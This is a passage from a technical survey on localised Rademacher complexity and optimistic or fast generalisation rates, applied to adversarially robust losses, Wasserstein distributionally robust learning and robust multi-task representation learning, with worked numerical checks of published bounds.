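Suppose the class contains only the two constant classifiers, and 50.5% of inputs have label 1. In a sample of 10,000, label 0 is in the majority about one time in six, and the learner then picks the wrong constant, with an excess risk of 0.01. The two classifiers disagree on every input, so the Bernstein condition with β = 1 needs B = 100. If the imbalance shrinks like 1/√n, the excess risk after a wrong choice does too, and B grows like √n. This can happen even when each input determines its label exactly, in which case the class doesn't contain the Bayes classifier.

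A localised bound can be slow even when the learning problem is easy. Koltchinskii considers strings of N + 1 random bits, where function j returns bit j as its loss. Every function has risk 1/2, so any choice has zero excess risk. But any two functions differ on half of all strings, so the set of near-minimisers never shrinks, and the basic localised bound stays at order √(log N/n) or above. Koltchinskii instead measures how far each near-minimiser is from its closest exact minimiser, which reduces the bound to order 1/n.

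Even with β = 1, localisation may fail to reduce the complexity of a large class. Consider linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, and let λⱼ be the mean squared size of the images along their j-th principal direction. A result of Mendelson, which Koltchinskii quotes for kernel methods, puts the local complexity at the order of

√((1/n)·Σⱼ min(λⱼ, r)).

If images of length 1 vary equally in all D directions, every λⱼ is 1/D, and lowering r has no effect until r falls below 1/D. The fixed point is D/n if n exceeds D², and 1/√n otherwise. With D = 784, localisation would improve the rate only for samples larger than about 615,000 images. It helps with smaller samples when the images vary mainly in a few directions. For a Gaussian kernel on an interval, where λⱼ falls faster than exponentially, Ohn and Kim obtain a rate of log n/n.

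Localisation also does not generally give a fast rate for the generalisation gap. Even for a single fixed classifier with a 10% error rate, the training error has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n, which is 0.003 for n = 10,000. The main theorem doesn't contradict this, because it multiplies Pₙg by K/(K − 1), which is larger than 1. Excess risk can shrink faster because f̂ and f* make mostly the same errors, and the fluctuations from these shared errors cancel.

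### Which neighbourhood?

Authors define the neighbourhood in different ways, and the choice determines when a bound is fast:

| Members of the neighbourhood | When the rate is fast | Computable from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at most r | Best risk close to zero | No |
| Excess risk at most r | Near-minimisers close together | No |
| Mean of (f − f*)² at most r | Bernstein condition | No |
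| Training average of (f − f̂)² at most r | Bernstein condition, convex class | Yes |

Suppose f* misclassifies 10% of inputs, and another classifier f misclassifies 10.5% and disagrees with f* on 20%. At r = 0.01, the neighbourhood defined by excess risk contains f, whose excess risk is 0.005. The neighbourhood defined by squared distance excludes f, because the mean of (f − f*)² is 0.2 for labels 0 and 1. The neighbourhood defined by risk excludes both classifiers, because both risks exceed 0.01.

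Localising by risk needs no noise condition, because a loss between 0 and 1 always has variance at most equal to its mean. Bartlett and colleagues show that the excess risk of f̂ is at most a constant times (√(L·r*) + r*), where L is the lowest risk in the class. This is an optimistic rate, and smooth losses give bounds of the same form.

The first three neighbourhoods depend on the unknown distribution. To obtain a bound that a learner can compute, Bartlett and colleagues replace f* with f̂ and true averages with training averages. They show that, with high probability, a ball of squared radius r in the true distance lies inside a ball of squared radius 2r in the empirical distance if r is large enough compared with the local complexity. In a typical case, the theory guarantees only that the computed fixed point is between 1 and 3,969 times the true one, but this factor does not enter the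 error bound.

A neighbourhood based on training loss can also fail to shrink. Lugosi and Wegkamp had earlier used a neighbourhood of functions whose training loss is at most r plus 16 times that of f̂. If f̂ has 5% training error, this set includes classifiers with 80% training error, however small r is.

### Uniform localised convergence

Xu and Zeevi, in *Towards Problem-dependent Optimal Learning Rates*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, replace the rescaling argument with a simpler one. Suppose that, for each fixed radius r, the deviations (P − Pₙ)g of all functions with T(g) ≤ r are at most ψ(r) with high probability. Apply this at the radii r₀, 2r₀, 4r₀ and so on, up to the largest possible value of T. Every function with T(g) > r₀ lies between two neighbouring radii, so all of them satisfy

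(P − Pₙ)g ≤ ψ(2T(g))

at once. The only cost is a smaller failure probability at each radius. If T(g) is at most 1 and r₀ is one millionth, this raises log(1/δ) from 3 to about 6 at 95% confidence.

The argument requires neither a sub-root ψ nor a Bernstein condition. Its bound matches the older theorem's when ψ(r) is proportional to √r, as in the d-dimensional case, and improves on it for richer classes. For example, suppose ψ(r) = r^(1/4)/√n, n = 10,000 and the best risk L is 0.04. Ignoring constants, the older optimistic bound √(L·r*) is 0.0093, while Xu and Zeevi's bound ψ(L) is 0.0045.

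A fast rate still requires T(g) to be small for the predictor that the learner returns, and empirical risk minimisation does not always ensure this. Xu and Zeevi cite a problem in which the best predictor's loss has zero variance and another learner achieves a rate of order log n/n, but empirical risk minimisation converges more slowly than 1/√n. Their own learner adds a penalty for predictors whose training losses vary widely, and its error bound depends on the variance of the best predictor's loss.

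## How were optimistic rates extended to robust losses?

Localising by risk gives an optimistic rate if the local complexity shrinks like √r as the risk limit r falls. For norm-bounded classes such as neural networks, the contraction lemma doesn't establish this shrinkage, because it multiplies the complexity of the whole class by the steepest slope of the loss, and neither depends on r. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) replaced the steepest slope with one that falls as the loss does. Its argument carries over to robust losses almost unchanged.

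### Small losses change slowly

A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H per unit of change in the prediction. The squared loss (t − y)² has H = 2. Srebro and colleagues show that if a smooth loss is never negative, its slope at a prediction t is at most √(4Hℓ(t)). The slope can flatten only gradually, so a loss that was small but steep would fall below zero at a nearby prediction. With the squared loss, moving a correct prediction by 0.1 raises the loss from 0 to 0.01, but moving a prediction already off by 1 another 0.1 from the target raises it from 1 to 1.21.

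By the chain rule, the square root of the loss then has slope at most √H. For any two predictions a and b this gives

(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b))² ≤ 2H·(ℓ(a) + ℓ(b))·(a − b)².

Srebro and colleagues prove this inequality with 6 in place of 2.

If two predictors each have training loss at most r and their predictions differ by at most ζ on every training example, averaging the inequality over the sample shows that the root-mean-square difference between their losses is at most 2ζ√(Hr). So when r is small, a coarse cover of the predictors is also a fine cover of their losses. A λ-Lipschitz loss would give only the bound λζ, which does not shrink with r.

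In many norm-bounded classes, the logarithm of the covering number at accuracy ζ is at most V/ζ² for some V. Dudley's integral then puts the local complexity at the order of √(HVr/n), up to logarithms. Its fixed point is r* = HV/n. The gap of a predictor with risk L is at most of order √(L·r*), so L ≤ L̂ + √(L·r*), where L̂ is its training loss and constants are left out. Solving for L gives L ≤ L̂ + √(L̂·r*) + r*. For an empirical risk minimiser, the excess risk is then at most of order

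√(L*·HV/n) + HV/n,

where L* is the lowest risk in the class.

The published constants are very large. Srebro and colleagues obtain r* = 2,646·H·log³(64n)·R², where R is the Rademacher complexity of the predictors on the worst possible sample. With H = 1 and R = 1/√n, the resulting bound needs more than five billion examples to fall below 1. They also report that average complexity cannot replace worst-case complexity for the squared loss, because a class from matrix completion has small average complexity and still fails to generalise.

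Optimistic rates for norm-bounded classes require a smooth loss. In a slightly rescaled version of an example by Srebro and colleagues, each input is one of 2n perpendicular unit vectors, and its label is 1/√(2n) or −1/√(2n), with an unknown sign for each vector. A linear predictor with weights of length 1 fits all the labels exactly, so L* = 0. But n examples leave at least half of the signs unseen. Under the absolute loss |t − y|, the learner's expected risk is at least 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 for n = 10,000. Under the squared loss, predicting zero for the unseen vectors adds at most 1/(2n) to the risk, or 0.00005 for the same n.

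Optimistic rates for classes of finite dimension do not require smoothness, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's first-order bound has the same form for the robust 0-1 loss. For norm-bounded classes, Srebro and colleagues prove that the term √(L*/n) is unavoidable even for the squared loss. Ordinary learning is a special case of robust learning, so any bound for these classes that covers every attack must also contain this term.

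### The same step under attack

Let f₁ and f₂ be two predictors and (x, y) an example on which f₁ has the larger robust loss. Let x̄ be the image in U(x) where the loss of f₁ is highest. By the inequality behind the covering-number bounds for deep networks, even if f₂ has a different worst image,

ℓ̃(f₁) − ℓ̃(f₂) ≤ ℓ(f₁(x̄)) − ℓ(f₂(x̄)).

The right-hand side compares two predictions for the same image and label, so the inequality for ordinary losses applies. Neither loss at x̄ exceeds the corresponding robust loss, which gives

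(ℓ̃(f₁) − ℓ̃(f₂))² ≤ 2H·(ℓ̃(f₁) + ℓ̃(f₂)) · max over x′ in U(x) of (f₁(x′) − f₂(x′))².

This inequality differs from the ordinary one only in requiring the predictions to be close on all of U(x). The smoothness constant and the factor √r, which produces the fast rate, stay the same. The attacker affects the bound through V, because a cover of the predictors must be accurate on every attacked image as well as on the original ones.

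### A fast rate for adversarially trained networks

Mustafa and colleagues define a robust self-bounding loss as one that satisfies

|ℓ̃(f₁) − ℓ̃(f₂)| ≤ μ · max(ℓ̃(f₁), ℓ̃(f₂))^θ · max over x′ in U(x) of ‖f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)‖∞

for some μ > 0 and θ between 0 and 1/2. The predictions are now vectors with one score per class. A smooth loss has θ = 1/2, the case that gives the optimistic rate.

The paper's example is a smooth version of the ramp loss. It equals 1 for margins M ≤ 0, 0 for M ≥ γ, and 2(M/γ)³ − 3(M/γ)² + 1 in between. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and it is smooth with H = 6/γ². The main text gives μ = 4√6/γ and the appendix gives 2√6/γ. Only the larger value is valid, because the inequality requires μ to be at least 4√3/γ for margins just below γ.

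The theorem assumes that the loss lies in [0, b] and changes at a limited rate as the attacker's perturbation varies. It also assumes a covering number of the form above, with logarithm at most V/ζ², on the training sample enlarged by a grid of perturbations. The proof in fact needs the scores, and not only the loss, to be Lipschitz in the perturbation. Networks with bounded norms meet this condition under the usual additive attacks. For θ = 1/2 and b = 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

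R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + √(R̃ₙ(f)·(8r* + 4q)) + 106r* + 48q,

where q = (log(1/δ) + log log n)/n and

r* = (2μ²/n)·(16 + 40√V·log(√n/(4√2·μ)))².

This follows the proof in the appendix. The printed theorem multiplies log(1/δ) by log log n instead of adding them, and it drops a factor of √2 from one term of r*.

The bound depends on the empirical robust risk, not the best risk in the class. If the empirical robust risk is zero, the square-root term disappears and the remaining term is of order V/n, up to logarithmic factors. Under the smooth ramp loss, this risk is zero only if the classifier has a margin of at least γ at every point of U(x), for every training image x.

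For a network with l layers, inserting the covering bound from their slow-rate analysis gives V of order

l²·(A + ε√D)²·∏sⱼ²·Σ(aⱼ²/sⱼ²)

times a logarithm that grows in proportion to D under an ℓ∞ attack. As before, A limits the Euclidean length of the images, sⱼ the spectral norm of layer j, and aⱼ the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its weight vectors. Mustafa and colleagues call this the first fast-rate bound for adversarial deep learning, to the best of their knowledge.

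The fast term V/(γ²n) is roughly the square of the complexity term in the slow bound, so it is smaller only when that term is below 1. For the earlier linear example, with 784 pixels, images of length 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, V is about a million times an unspecified constant. With 60,000 images and that constant set to 1, V/n is about 18 and its square root is about 4, so neither rate is informative, and the fast one is larger. The explicit constants greatly increase the number of images needed. Even if V were 1, the term 106r* would fall below 1 only after about 1.6 billion images.

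In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues weakened the assumptions by not requiring the loss to vary gradually with the attacker's setting. Instead, they require the predictors to be Lipschitz in the image and every attacked image to remain in the input domain. Their result covers, for example, an attack that leaves an image alone when the setting is zero and otherwise moves it by exactly one unit. The theorem of Mustafa and colleagues does not cover this attack, because the attacked image jumps as the setting moves away from zero.

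They also avoid assuming a particular form for the covering number. Their proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions that counts only points where the functions differ by a minimum amount. The resulting bound on the local complexity is a product of three factors: √(Hr), the worst-case Rademacher complexity of the ordinary predictors, and an attack factor of order √D, up to logarithms. (The printed theorem omits √r, but the proof contains it.) The attack radius appears only inside a logarithm, so shrinking it barely reduces the bound until a single grid point covers U(x).

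### How close to zero must the best robust risk be?

If c is the complexity divided by n, the optimistic bound on the excess risk is √(L*·c) + c, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two terms are equal when c = L*, where the bound is 2L*. The fast term, c, is therefore the larger one only while the bound is above about twice the best risk, L*. That threshold is 0.8 if L* = 0.4 and 0.1 if L* = 0.05.

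For a class with complexity 1,000, the bounds are:

| Examples | L* = 0 | L* = 0.05 | L* = 0.4 | Slow rate √c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.100 |
| 1 million | 0.0010 | 0.0081 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0064 | 0.010 |

Using 100 times as much data divides the bound by 100 when L* = 0, by about 14 when L* = 0.05 and by about 11 when L* = 0.4, compared with 10 at the slow rate. Reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes 100,000 examples when L* = 0, about 690,000 when L* = 0.05 and 4.2 million when L* = 0.4, compared with 10 million at the slow rate. At L* = 0.4, the optimistic bound therefore requires less than half as much data as the slow rate, but almost all of this reduction comes from the constant √L* rather than from a faster rate.

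Srebro and colleagues argue that optimistic bounds imply fast rates in practice, because people choose classes in which L* is small. They point out that the risk approaches 1.01·L* at the rate 1/n, even if it approaches L* more slowly. In the notation above, the risk is at most 1.01·L* + 26c. This second bound follows from the optimistic bound by the AM-GM inequality, so it is never stronger. Choosing a class with small L* is also harder with an attacker, because one predictor has to be right on every image in U(x).

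Here L* is the best robust risk under the smooth loss, which counts images with small positive margins as partly wrong. Lowering γ reduces L* but increases H = 6/γ². Suppose that halving γ reduces L* from 0.05 to 0.02 and raises c from 0.001 to 0.004. The bound on the excess risk then rises from 0.008 to 0.013, but the bound on the total risk falls from 0.058 to 0.033, so the margin with the smaller excess risk bound is not always the better choice.

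### Learning a robust representation from other tasks

Someone who needs a robust classifier for a new task may have few labelled images for it and many for related tasks. Watkins and colleagues analyse a learner with t source tasks, n examples of each, and m examples of the target task. All the tasks share a representation that maps an image to k features, and each task has its own simple, often linear, predictor on top. The learner first trains the representation and all the source predictors together on attacked images. It then freezes the representation and trains only the target predictor, also on attacked images.

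The guarantee assumes that all tasks have the same distribution of images and that one representation is optimal for all of them. It also needs what Watkins and colleagues call robust task diversity. For every representation, with the best predictors on top of it, the excess robust risk on the target must be at most 1/ν times the average excess on the sources, plus a constant τ. If ν is small, a representation with low excess risk on the sources could still have high excess risk on the target.

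Let C₁ be the complexity of the simple predictors and C₂ that of the representations, and let S = D·C₁/n + D·C₂/(nt). For a Lipschitz loss, the excess robust risk on the target is at most of order

(1/ν)·√S + √(k·C₁/m) + τ,

up to logarithms. For a smooth non-negative loss, it is at most of order

√(L_tar·k·C₁/m) + k·C₁/m + (1/ν)·(√(L_src·S) + S) + τ,

where L_tar is the best robust risk on the target and L_src the average best robust risk on the sources.

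All nt source examples contribute to learning the representation, so the target examples are needed only to learn the simple predictor. The attack increases the number of target examples needed by a factor of k instead of D, because the frozen representation maps every attacked image to a point in k dimensions. For linear predictors on a linear representation, Watkins and colleagues take C₁ of order k and C₂ of order Dk². With D = 784, k = 10 and m = 10,000, the target part of the bound is 0.1 for a Lipschitz loss and 0.01 for a smooth loss with L_tar = 0, ignoring constants. With 100 source tasks, reducing S to 0.01 as well takes about 6.2 billion source examples in total. Training everything on the target task alone would require about as many target examples, so using source tasks reduces the target data needed but not the total data needed to learn the representation.

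The whole procedure has a fast rate only if both best risks are near zero. With S = 0.001 and ν = 1/2, the source part is 0.002 if L_src = 0 and 0.042 if L_src = 0.4. More target data does not reduce the source part, and no amount of data reduces the constant τ.

The general bound is also loose in at least one case. Watkins and colleagues compare it with earlier work by Deng and colleagues on linear representations under a particular model of the data. There the slow rate is √(k/m) + √(k²D/(nt)), which is smaller than theirs by a factor of √k in the target term and √D in the representation term. Their bound also has an extra term, √(Dk/n), which does not shrink with more source tasks. They attribute this term to their general rule for separating the complexity of the representation from that of the predictors.

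## How have local Rademacher complexities been applied to adversarial problems?

The optimistic rates for robust losses come from restricting the class to predictors with low risk. Other analyses of adversarial problems restrict it to losses with a small slope, to predictors with low robust training loss, or to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. The restriction to losses with a small slope came from treating the attacker as a shift in the data distribution.

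### The attacker as a shift in the distribution

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, fix a predictor and suppose that an attacker replaces every image x with the worst image in U(x). The predictor's robust risk under the original distribution P is then its ordinary risk under the distribution P′ of attacked images. Standard theory does not apply directly to P′, because P′ depends on the predictor. However, no image moves further than ε, so P′ always lies within Wasserstein distance ε of P. The robust risk is therefore at most the highest ordinary risk under any distribution within that distance of P.

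The Wasserstein ball gives the attacker more power than a limit on each image does, because it limits only the average movement. Suppose every image is correctly classified and lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary, and ε = 0.1. An attacker who can move each image by at most 0.1 can't fool the classifier on any of them. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the images by 1 and leave the rest alone, which raises the risk to 0.1. Tu and colleagues also let the distribution change labels, counting each change as a movement of 1, so the attacker could instead flip 10% of the labels.

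Write f(z) for the loss on a labelled example z and d for the distance between examples. A duality theorem by Gao and Kleywegt shows that the highest risk in the ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + E_P φ_λ(z) ], where φ_λ(z) = max over z′ of [ f(z′) − λ·d(z, z′) ].

The number λ acts as a price. The attacker may move an example anywhere, but pays λ per unit of distance.

To bound the gap between the highest true risk and the highest training risk, Tu and colleagues take the best price for the training sample and use it for the true distribution as well. The gap is then at most the largest deviation (P − Pₙ)φ_λ over all losses and prices. If two losses differ by at most ζ everywhere, their functions φ_λ also differ by at most ζ, by the inequality for maxima behind the deep-network covers. A cover of the losses and a grid of prices therefore cover every φ_λ. For losses between 0 and M, with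 probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor has robust risk at most

(highest training risk in the ball) + 24J/√n + 12√π·Λ·diam/√n + M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

J is Dudley's integral for the ordinary losses, with covers that must be accurate at every possible example. The diameter diam is the largest distance between two examples, and Λ is the length of the range that contains the optimal Lagrange multipliers. The first term can exceed the empirical robust risk, so the theorem bounds the robust risk but not the robust generalisation gap.

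The optimal dual variable is at most M/ε, so Λ shrinks as the attack strength ε grows. Tu and colleagues conclude that a stronger adversary might reduce the complexity of the class, because different predictors may perform equally badly against it. But J does not depend on ε, so the bound's complexity terms never fall below their value without an attacker.

They also state that the term with Λ vanishes at ε = 0. It can vanish there because a single large Lagrange multiplier works for every loss. For small positive ε, the best multiplier for each loss is close to that loss's steepest rise from a training example. If the class contains both flat and steep losses, Λ therefore stays close to the steepest rise in the class, however small ε is.

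The bound is also very loose. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, the term 24J/√n becomes 144WA√D/√n. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, with image vectors of length at most 10 and weight vectors of length at most 1, this term is 165, although the loss cannot exceed 11. The direct calculation for linear classifiers puts twice the complexity at about 0.09, even with an attack of Euclidean size 2.8. In the longer preprint, Tu and colleagues attribute the looseness partly to considering the worst distribution in the ball and partly to using covering numbers. They speculate that using Rademacher complexity could remove the dependence on dimension.

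### Localising by slope

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, removes this dependence in a related problem. (This is Rui Gao, not the Gao who studied FGSM losses.) The learner minimises the highest training risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, which should be an upper bound on the ordinary risk. A ball that contains the true distribution guarantees this, but it needs a radius of order n^(−1/D), which hardly shrinks as n grows when the data are images. Gao shows that a radius of order 1/√n is enough in many cases, up to an error of order 1/n.

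The proof starts with a single loss f whose steepest slope is ‖f‖. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), its true mean exceeds its training mean by at most ‖f‖√(τt/n). The constant τ measures the spread of the data. It exists if the data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and for bounded data it is at most twice the squared diameter. The slope plays the role of the variance in Talagrand's inequality, since a nearly flat loss has nearly the same value on every sample.

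Gao therefore defines the local complexity at radius r as the expected Rademacher complexity of all scaled-down losses cf with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 and squared slope at most r. The main assumption is that some sub-root function ψ(r) is an upper bound on this complexity. If r* is the fixed point of ψ, then with high probability every f in the class satisfies

Pf ≤ Pₙf + (2√(τt/n) + √(4r* + 2/n))·‖f‖ + 4r* + 2/n.

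The failure probability is e^(−t) times a factor that grows only like log n.

A linear score has slope at most √r exactly when ‖w‖₂ ≤ √r. For images of length at most A, the class of such scores has complexity at most A√(r/n). Setting this bound equal to r gives r* = A²/n, which does not depend on D. A covering argument in the same paper gives a radius of order √(D/n).

Gao's version of the theorem for losses composed with linear scores bounds the gap by about 0.72‖w‖₂ + 0.007 when A = 10, n = 60,000, the confidence is 95% and the loss has slope 1. This uses τ = 800, the general value for data of diameter 20, which accounts for 0.55 of the 0.72. The bound is 0.72 for a classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and 0.08 for one with ‖w‖₂ = 0.1, even if both belong to the same class. Localisation here replaces the largest slope in the class with the slope of the predictor in question. It does not produce a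 fast rate, because the leading term still shrinks like 1/√n.

The theorem also explains why minimising the worst case over a Wasserstein ball favours flat losses. If the data space is unbounded and the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far away, the highest training risk at radius ρ is exactly Pₙf + ρ‖f‖. Take the hinge loss with ‖w‖₂ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a margin of 2 on every image. An attacker limited to 0.1 per image causes no loss. Moving 1% of the images by 10 also averages 0.1 per image, but it lowers their margins to −8 and raises their hinge losses to 9, so the average loss is 0.09. Moving fewer images further brings the average loss closer to 0.1. Real images have limited pixel values and cannot move that far, so for them Pₙf + ρ‖f‖ is only an upper bound.

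Gao's theorem concerns ordinary risk, and its radius shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an attacker's ε stays fixed. It still implies a bound on the robust risk. An attack of size ε raises any loss by at most ε‖f‖, so

R̃(f) ≤ Pₙf + (ε + ρ)·‖f‖ + 4r* + 2/n,

where ρ is the factor in front of ‖f‖ in the theorem. The training part, Pₙf + ε‖f‖, can be far above the robust training loss, as the hinge example shows, so this is another upper-bounding surrogate. It is particularly loose for a deep network that is steep in only a few places, because ‖f‖ is the steepest slope anywhere.

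Outside the linear case, the result depends on whether a small slope implies a small complexity. For kernel methods, which apply a linear function to nonlinear features of the image, Gao assumes that the mean squared gradient of each function is at least ζ times its squared norm. The fixed point is then 4σ²/(nζ), where σ² is the mean squared length of the features. If some functions have a large norm but are almost flat, ζ is close to zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

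Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, remove the error of order 1/n. They prove that, simultaneously for every loss in the class, the highest training risk in the ball is at least the true ordinary risk, and their result covers ReLU networks. Their proof uses Dudley's integral over the whole class instead of localisation. For a parametric model, this integral grows like the square root of the number of parameters. The guarantee also requires a sufficiently large sample and a radius below a critical value, above which the worst case for some predictor is its maximum loss. If the cost of moving an example is the squared distance, their radius of order 1/√n corresponds to a distance of order n^(−1/4).

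### A fast rate for robust preference learning

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, report fast rates for fine-tuning language models under distribution shift. They train on human preferences between two answers to the same prompt, and guard against deployment to people with different preferences. The possible shifts form a ball in Wasserstein distance or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An adversary with a KL budget can reweight the kinds of example that occur in the data but cannot create new ones, so the KL version does not model an attack on images.

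For d features, earlier analyses bounded the squared error of the learned parameters by a term of order √(d/n). Sahu and Wells reduce this to d/n, up to logarithms, using local Rademacher complexity. They assume that rewards are linear and that, under every distribution in the ball, the feature differences between the two answers vary by at least κ in every direction. Their squared-error objective is then strongly convex, which serves the same purpose as a Bernstein condition by ensuring that any parameters with nearly the lowest worst-case loss are close to the best ones.

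The rate also depends on d through κ. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, κ is at most 4/d, so the term d/(κ²n) in the Wasserstein bound is at least d³/(16n).

### Localising by robust training loss

Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2021), in *The Benefits of Adversarial Defence in Generalisation*, apply localisation to the robust loss itself. Let f̂ be a robust empirical risk minimiser, and let N contain every predictor in F whose empirical robust risk is at most R̃ₙ(f̂) + φ₂. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

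R̃(f̂) ≤ R̃ₙ(f̂) + Fit(N) + φ₃,

where φ₂ and φ₃ are confidence terms that a learner can compute from the data. To calculate Fit(N), replace the training labels with random labels σᵢ and find the predictor in N with the lowest robust loss on them:

Fit(N) = 1 − 2·inf over f in N of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in U(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), σᵢ).

Fit is 1 if some predictor matches all the random labels even under attack, and 0 if the lowest robust loss is 1/2. Oneto and colleagues omit the proof of the bound for lack of space.

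Their experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. They train linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 to tell 0 from 1, and 5 from 6, with 100 training images and 1,000 test images per class. They repeat each experiment 30 times and vary the radius of an ℓ₂ attack from 0 to 3. The loss is a hinge loss divided by 2 and cut off at 1, so under attack it is

(1 − y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₂)/2,

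limited to values between 0 and 1. As the radius grows, Fit falls over the whole class and falls even more over the neighbourhood, while the training loss rises by less. The sum of training loss and Fit is therefore lowest at some intermediate radius. Oneto and colleagues conclude that defending against attacks makes it easier to estimate how well a classifier generalises. The plotted bounds leave out the confidence terms.

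### Does an attacker lower the complexity?

This conclusion and the linear lower bound concern different quantities, although they seem to contradict each other. Yin and colleagues proved the lower bound, which states that an attacker never lowers the Rademacher complexity of the margins. Oneto and colleagues cite them as the basis for their claim that complexity falls.

Without an attacker, the average of Fit over the random labels is twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. This holds when the loss satisfies ℓ(f(x), −y) = 1 − ℓ(f(x), y), as the 0-1 loss and the cut-off hinge loss do. For example, if the loss on an image is 0.3, flipping its label makes it 0.7. Because of this symmetry, fitting random labels is equivalent to correlating the losses with random signs.

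The maximum over U(x) breaks the symmetry. Suppose the loss on the images in U(x) ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 with the true label, and therefore from 0.4 to 0.7 with the flipped label. The robust loss with the flipped label is then 0.7, not 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses, the random sign multiplies the highest true-label loss, 0.6. In Fit, a flipped label contributes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is the lowest true-label loss. On average, Fit is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses, and can be much smaller.

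Fit cannot simply replace the Rademacher complexity in the bound, as a class with a single classifier shows. Suppose an attacker can change this classifier's prediction on 30% of images. Under attack, the classifier gets all of those images wrong whatever their random labels are, and on average it gets half of the rest wrong. Its robust error on random labels is 0.65, so Fit is 1 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.30. Apart from the confidence terms, the bound would require the robust risk to be at least 0.30 below the robust training error. But for a fixed classifier, the robust training error converges to the robust risk as the sample grows, so the bound is false once the confidence terms are small enough.

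The linear class in the experiment contains w = 0, whose loss is always 1/2, so Fit cannot be negative there. It can still be too small. Take 200 perpendicular images of length 0.5 and an ℓ₂ attack with ε at most 0.5. The robust loss then stays between 0 and 1 without any cut-off, and

Fit = max(0, 0.035 − ε).

An attack of radius 0.1 reduces Fit to zero. But twice the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses is at least 0.035 for every ε in this range, by the same sign-reversal argument that proves the linear lower bound. The attack penalty again cancels from each classifier's robust generalisation gap, so the gap does not depend on ε.

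| Quantity for linear classifiers | Effect of an attack |
|---|---|
| Rademacher complexity of the worst-case margins | Never lower than without an attack |
| Rademacher complexity of the robust losses | Can rise or fall |
| Fit to random labels over the whole class | Never rises |

A strong enough attack can lower the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses, which the standard generalisation theorem uses, so the conclusion of Oneto and colleagues holds in some cases. But the fall in Fit over the whole class is not evidence for it. Fit could not have risen in any experiment, because enlarging U(x) can only raise the robust loss on random labels.

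### An attack can enlarge the neighbourhood

Oneto and colleagues also claim that Fit over the neighbourhood is never larger with an attacker than without one. This claim does not follow from the result for the whole class, because the attack changes which predictors belong to the neighbourhood.

Suppose the sample has 100 images with each label, and the class contains three classifiers. The first is right on every training image, the second always predicts +1, and the third always predicts −1. Without an attacker, their training errors are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If φ₂ is below 0.5, the neighbourhood contains only the first classifier, and its Fit is zero on average. Now suppose an attacker can fool the first classifier on half of the images. The attacker cannot fool the two constant classifiers, so all three robust training errors are 0.5 and the neighbourhood contains the whole class. The better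 of the two constant classifiers matches more than half of the random labels in most draws, so Fit is at least 0.056 on average.

In the MNIST experiment the localised value did fall as the attack grew, so this reversal did not occur on those two tasks.

The main theorem of Bartlett et al. already applies to robust losses, so a localised bound for these losses does not require a new proof of this kind. The remaining step is to bound the local Rademacher complexity with the true labels inside the maximum, which Mustafa et al. and Watkins et al. do for smooth losses.

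### Distance from the initial weights

In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) restrict the class to networks whose weights are close to their random starting values W₀. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and training changes only the first layer. Near W₀, the score is almost linear in the weights, with features determined by W₀. Li and Telgarsky analyse this linear approximation for inputs of length at most 1.

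Let ρ now denote the scale of the network's output, and suppose the weights may move a distance of at most B. With high probability over W₀, the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case margins is at most

(ρB/√n)·[1 + τ̃·(1 + √(m·log(mn/τ̃²)))].

The quantity τ̃ grows with the length τ of the largest perturbation. For wide networks and small attacks, it is roughly √(2τ). Without an attacker, τ̃ is zero, so the terms that contain it disappear and only ρB/√n remains.

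The proof splits each worst-case margin into the clean margin and the change that the attacker causes. An existing bound applies to the clean margin. To bound the change, the proof uses the fact that all the linearised networks have the same features and similar weights, so a given perturbation affects them all similarly. A cover of the weights then gives a term that shrinks like 1/√n, whereas bounding the largest change separately for each network would give a term that grows in proportion to m and does not shrink with n.

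With ρB = 1, τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 60,000 images, the bound is 0.23 for 100 hidden units, compared with 0.004 without an attacker. For 10,000 hidden units, the bound is about 1.6, which is uninformative. The complexity cannot exceed 1 in this example, because moving the weights by B changes any worst-case margin by at most ρB.

This kind of neighbourhood differs from those in localisation theory. The learner draws W₀ before seeing the data, so the ball around it is a fixed class and the standard theorem applies directly. Networks in the ball may have very different risks. No fixed-point argument shrinks the ball as n grows, and the rate stays at 1/√n.

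The small ball is useful because Li and Telgarsky also show that adversarial training finds a good network inside it, if training stops before the weights leave. They prove that, for general data distributions, the robust risk under the logistic loss then approaches the lowest value any predictor can achieve. For example, √n hidden units and n training steps are enough. The width m must grow more slowly than n, because the attack contributes an error of order √(τm/n), up to other factors. The proof assumes that training finds the exact worst perturbation of every image at every step.

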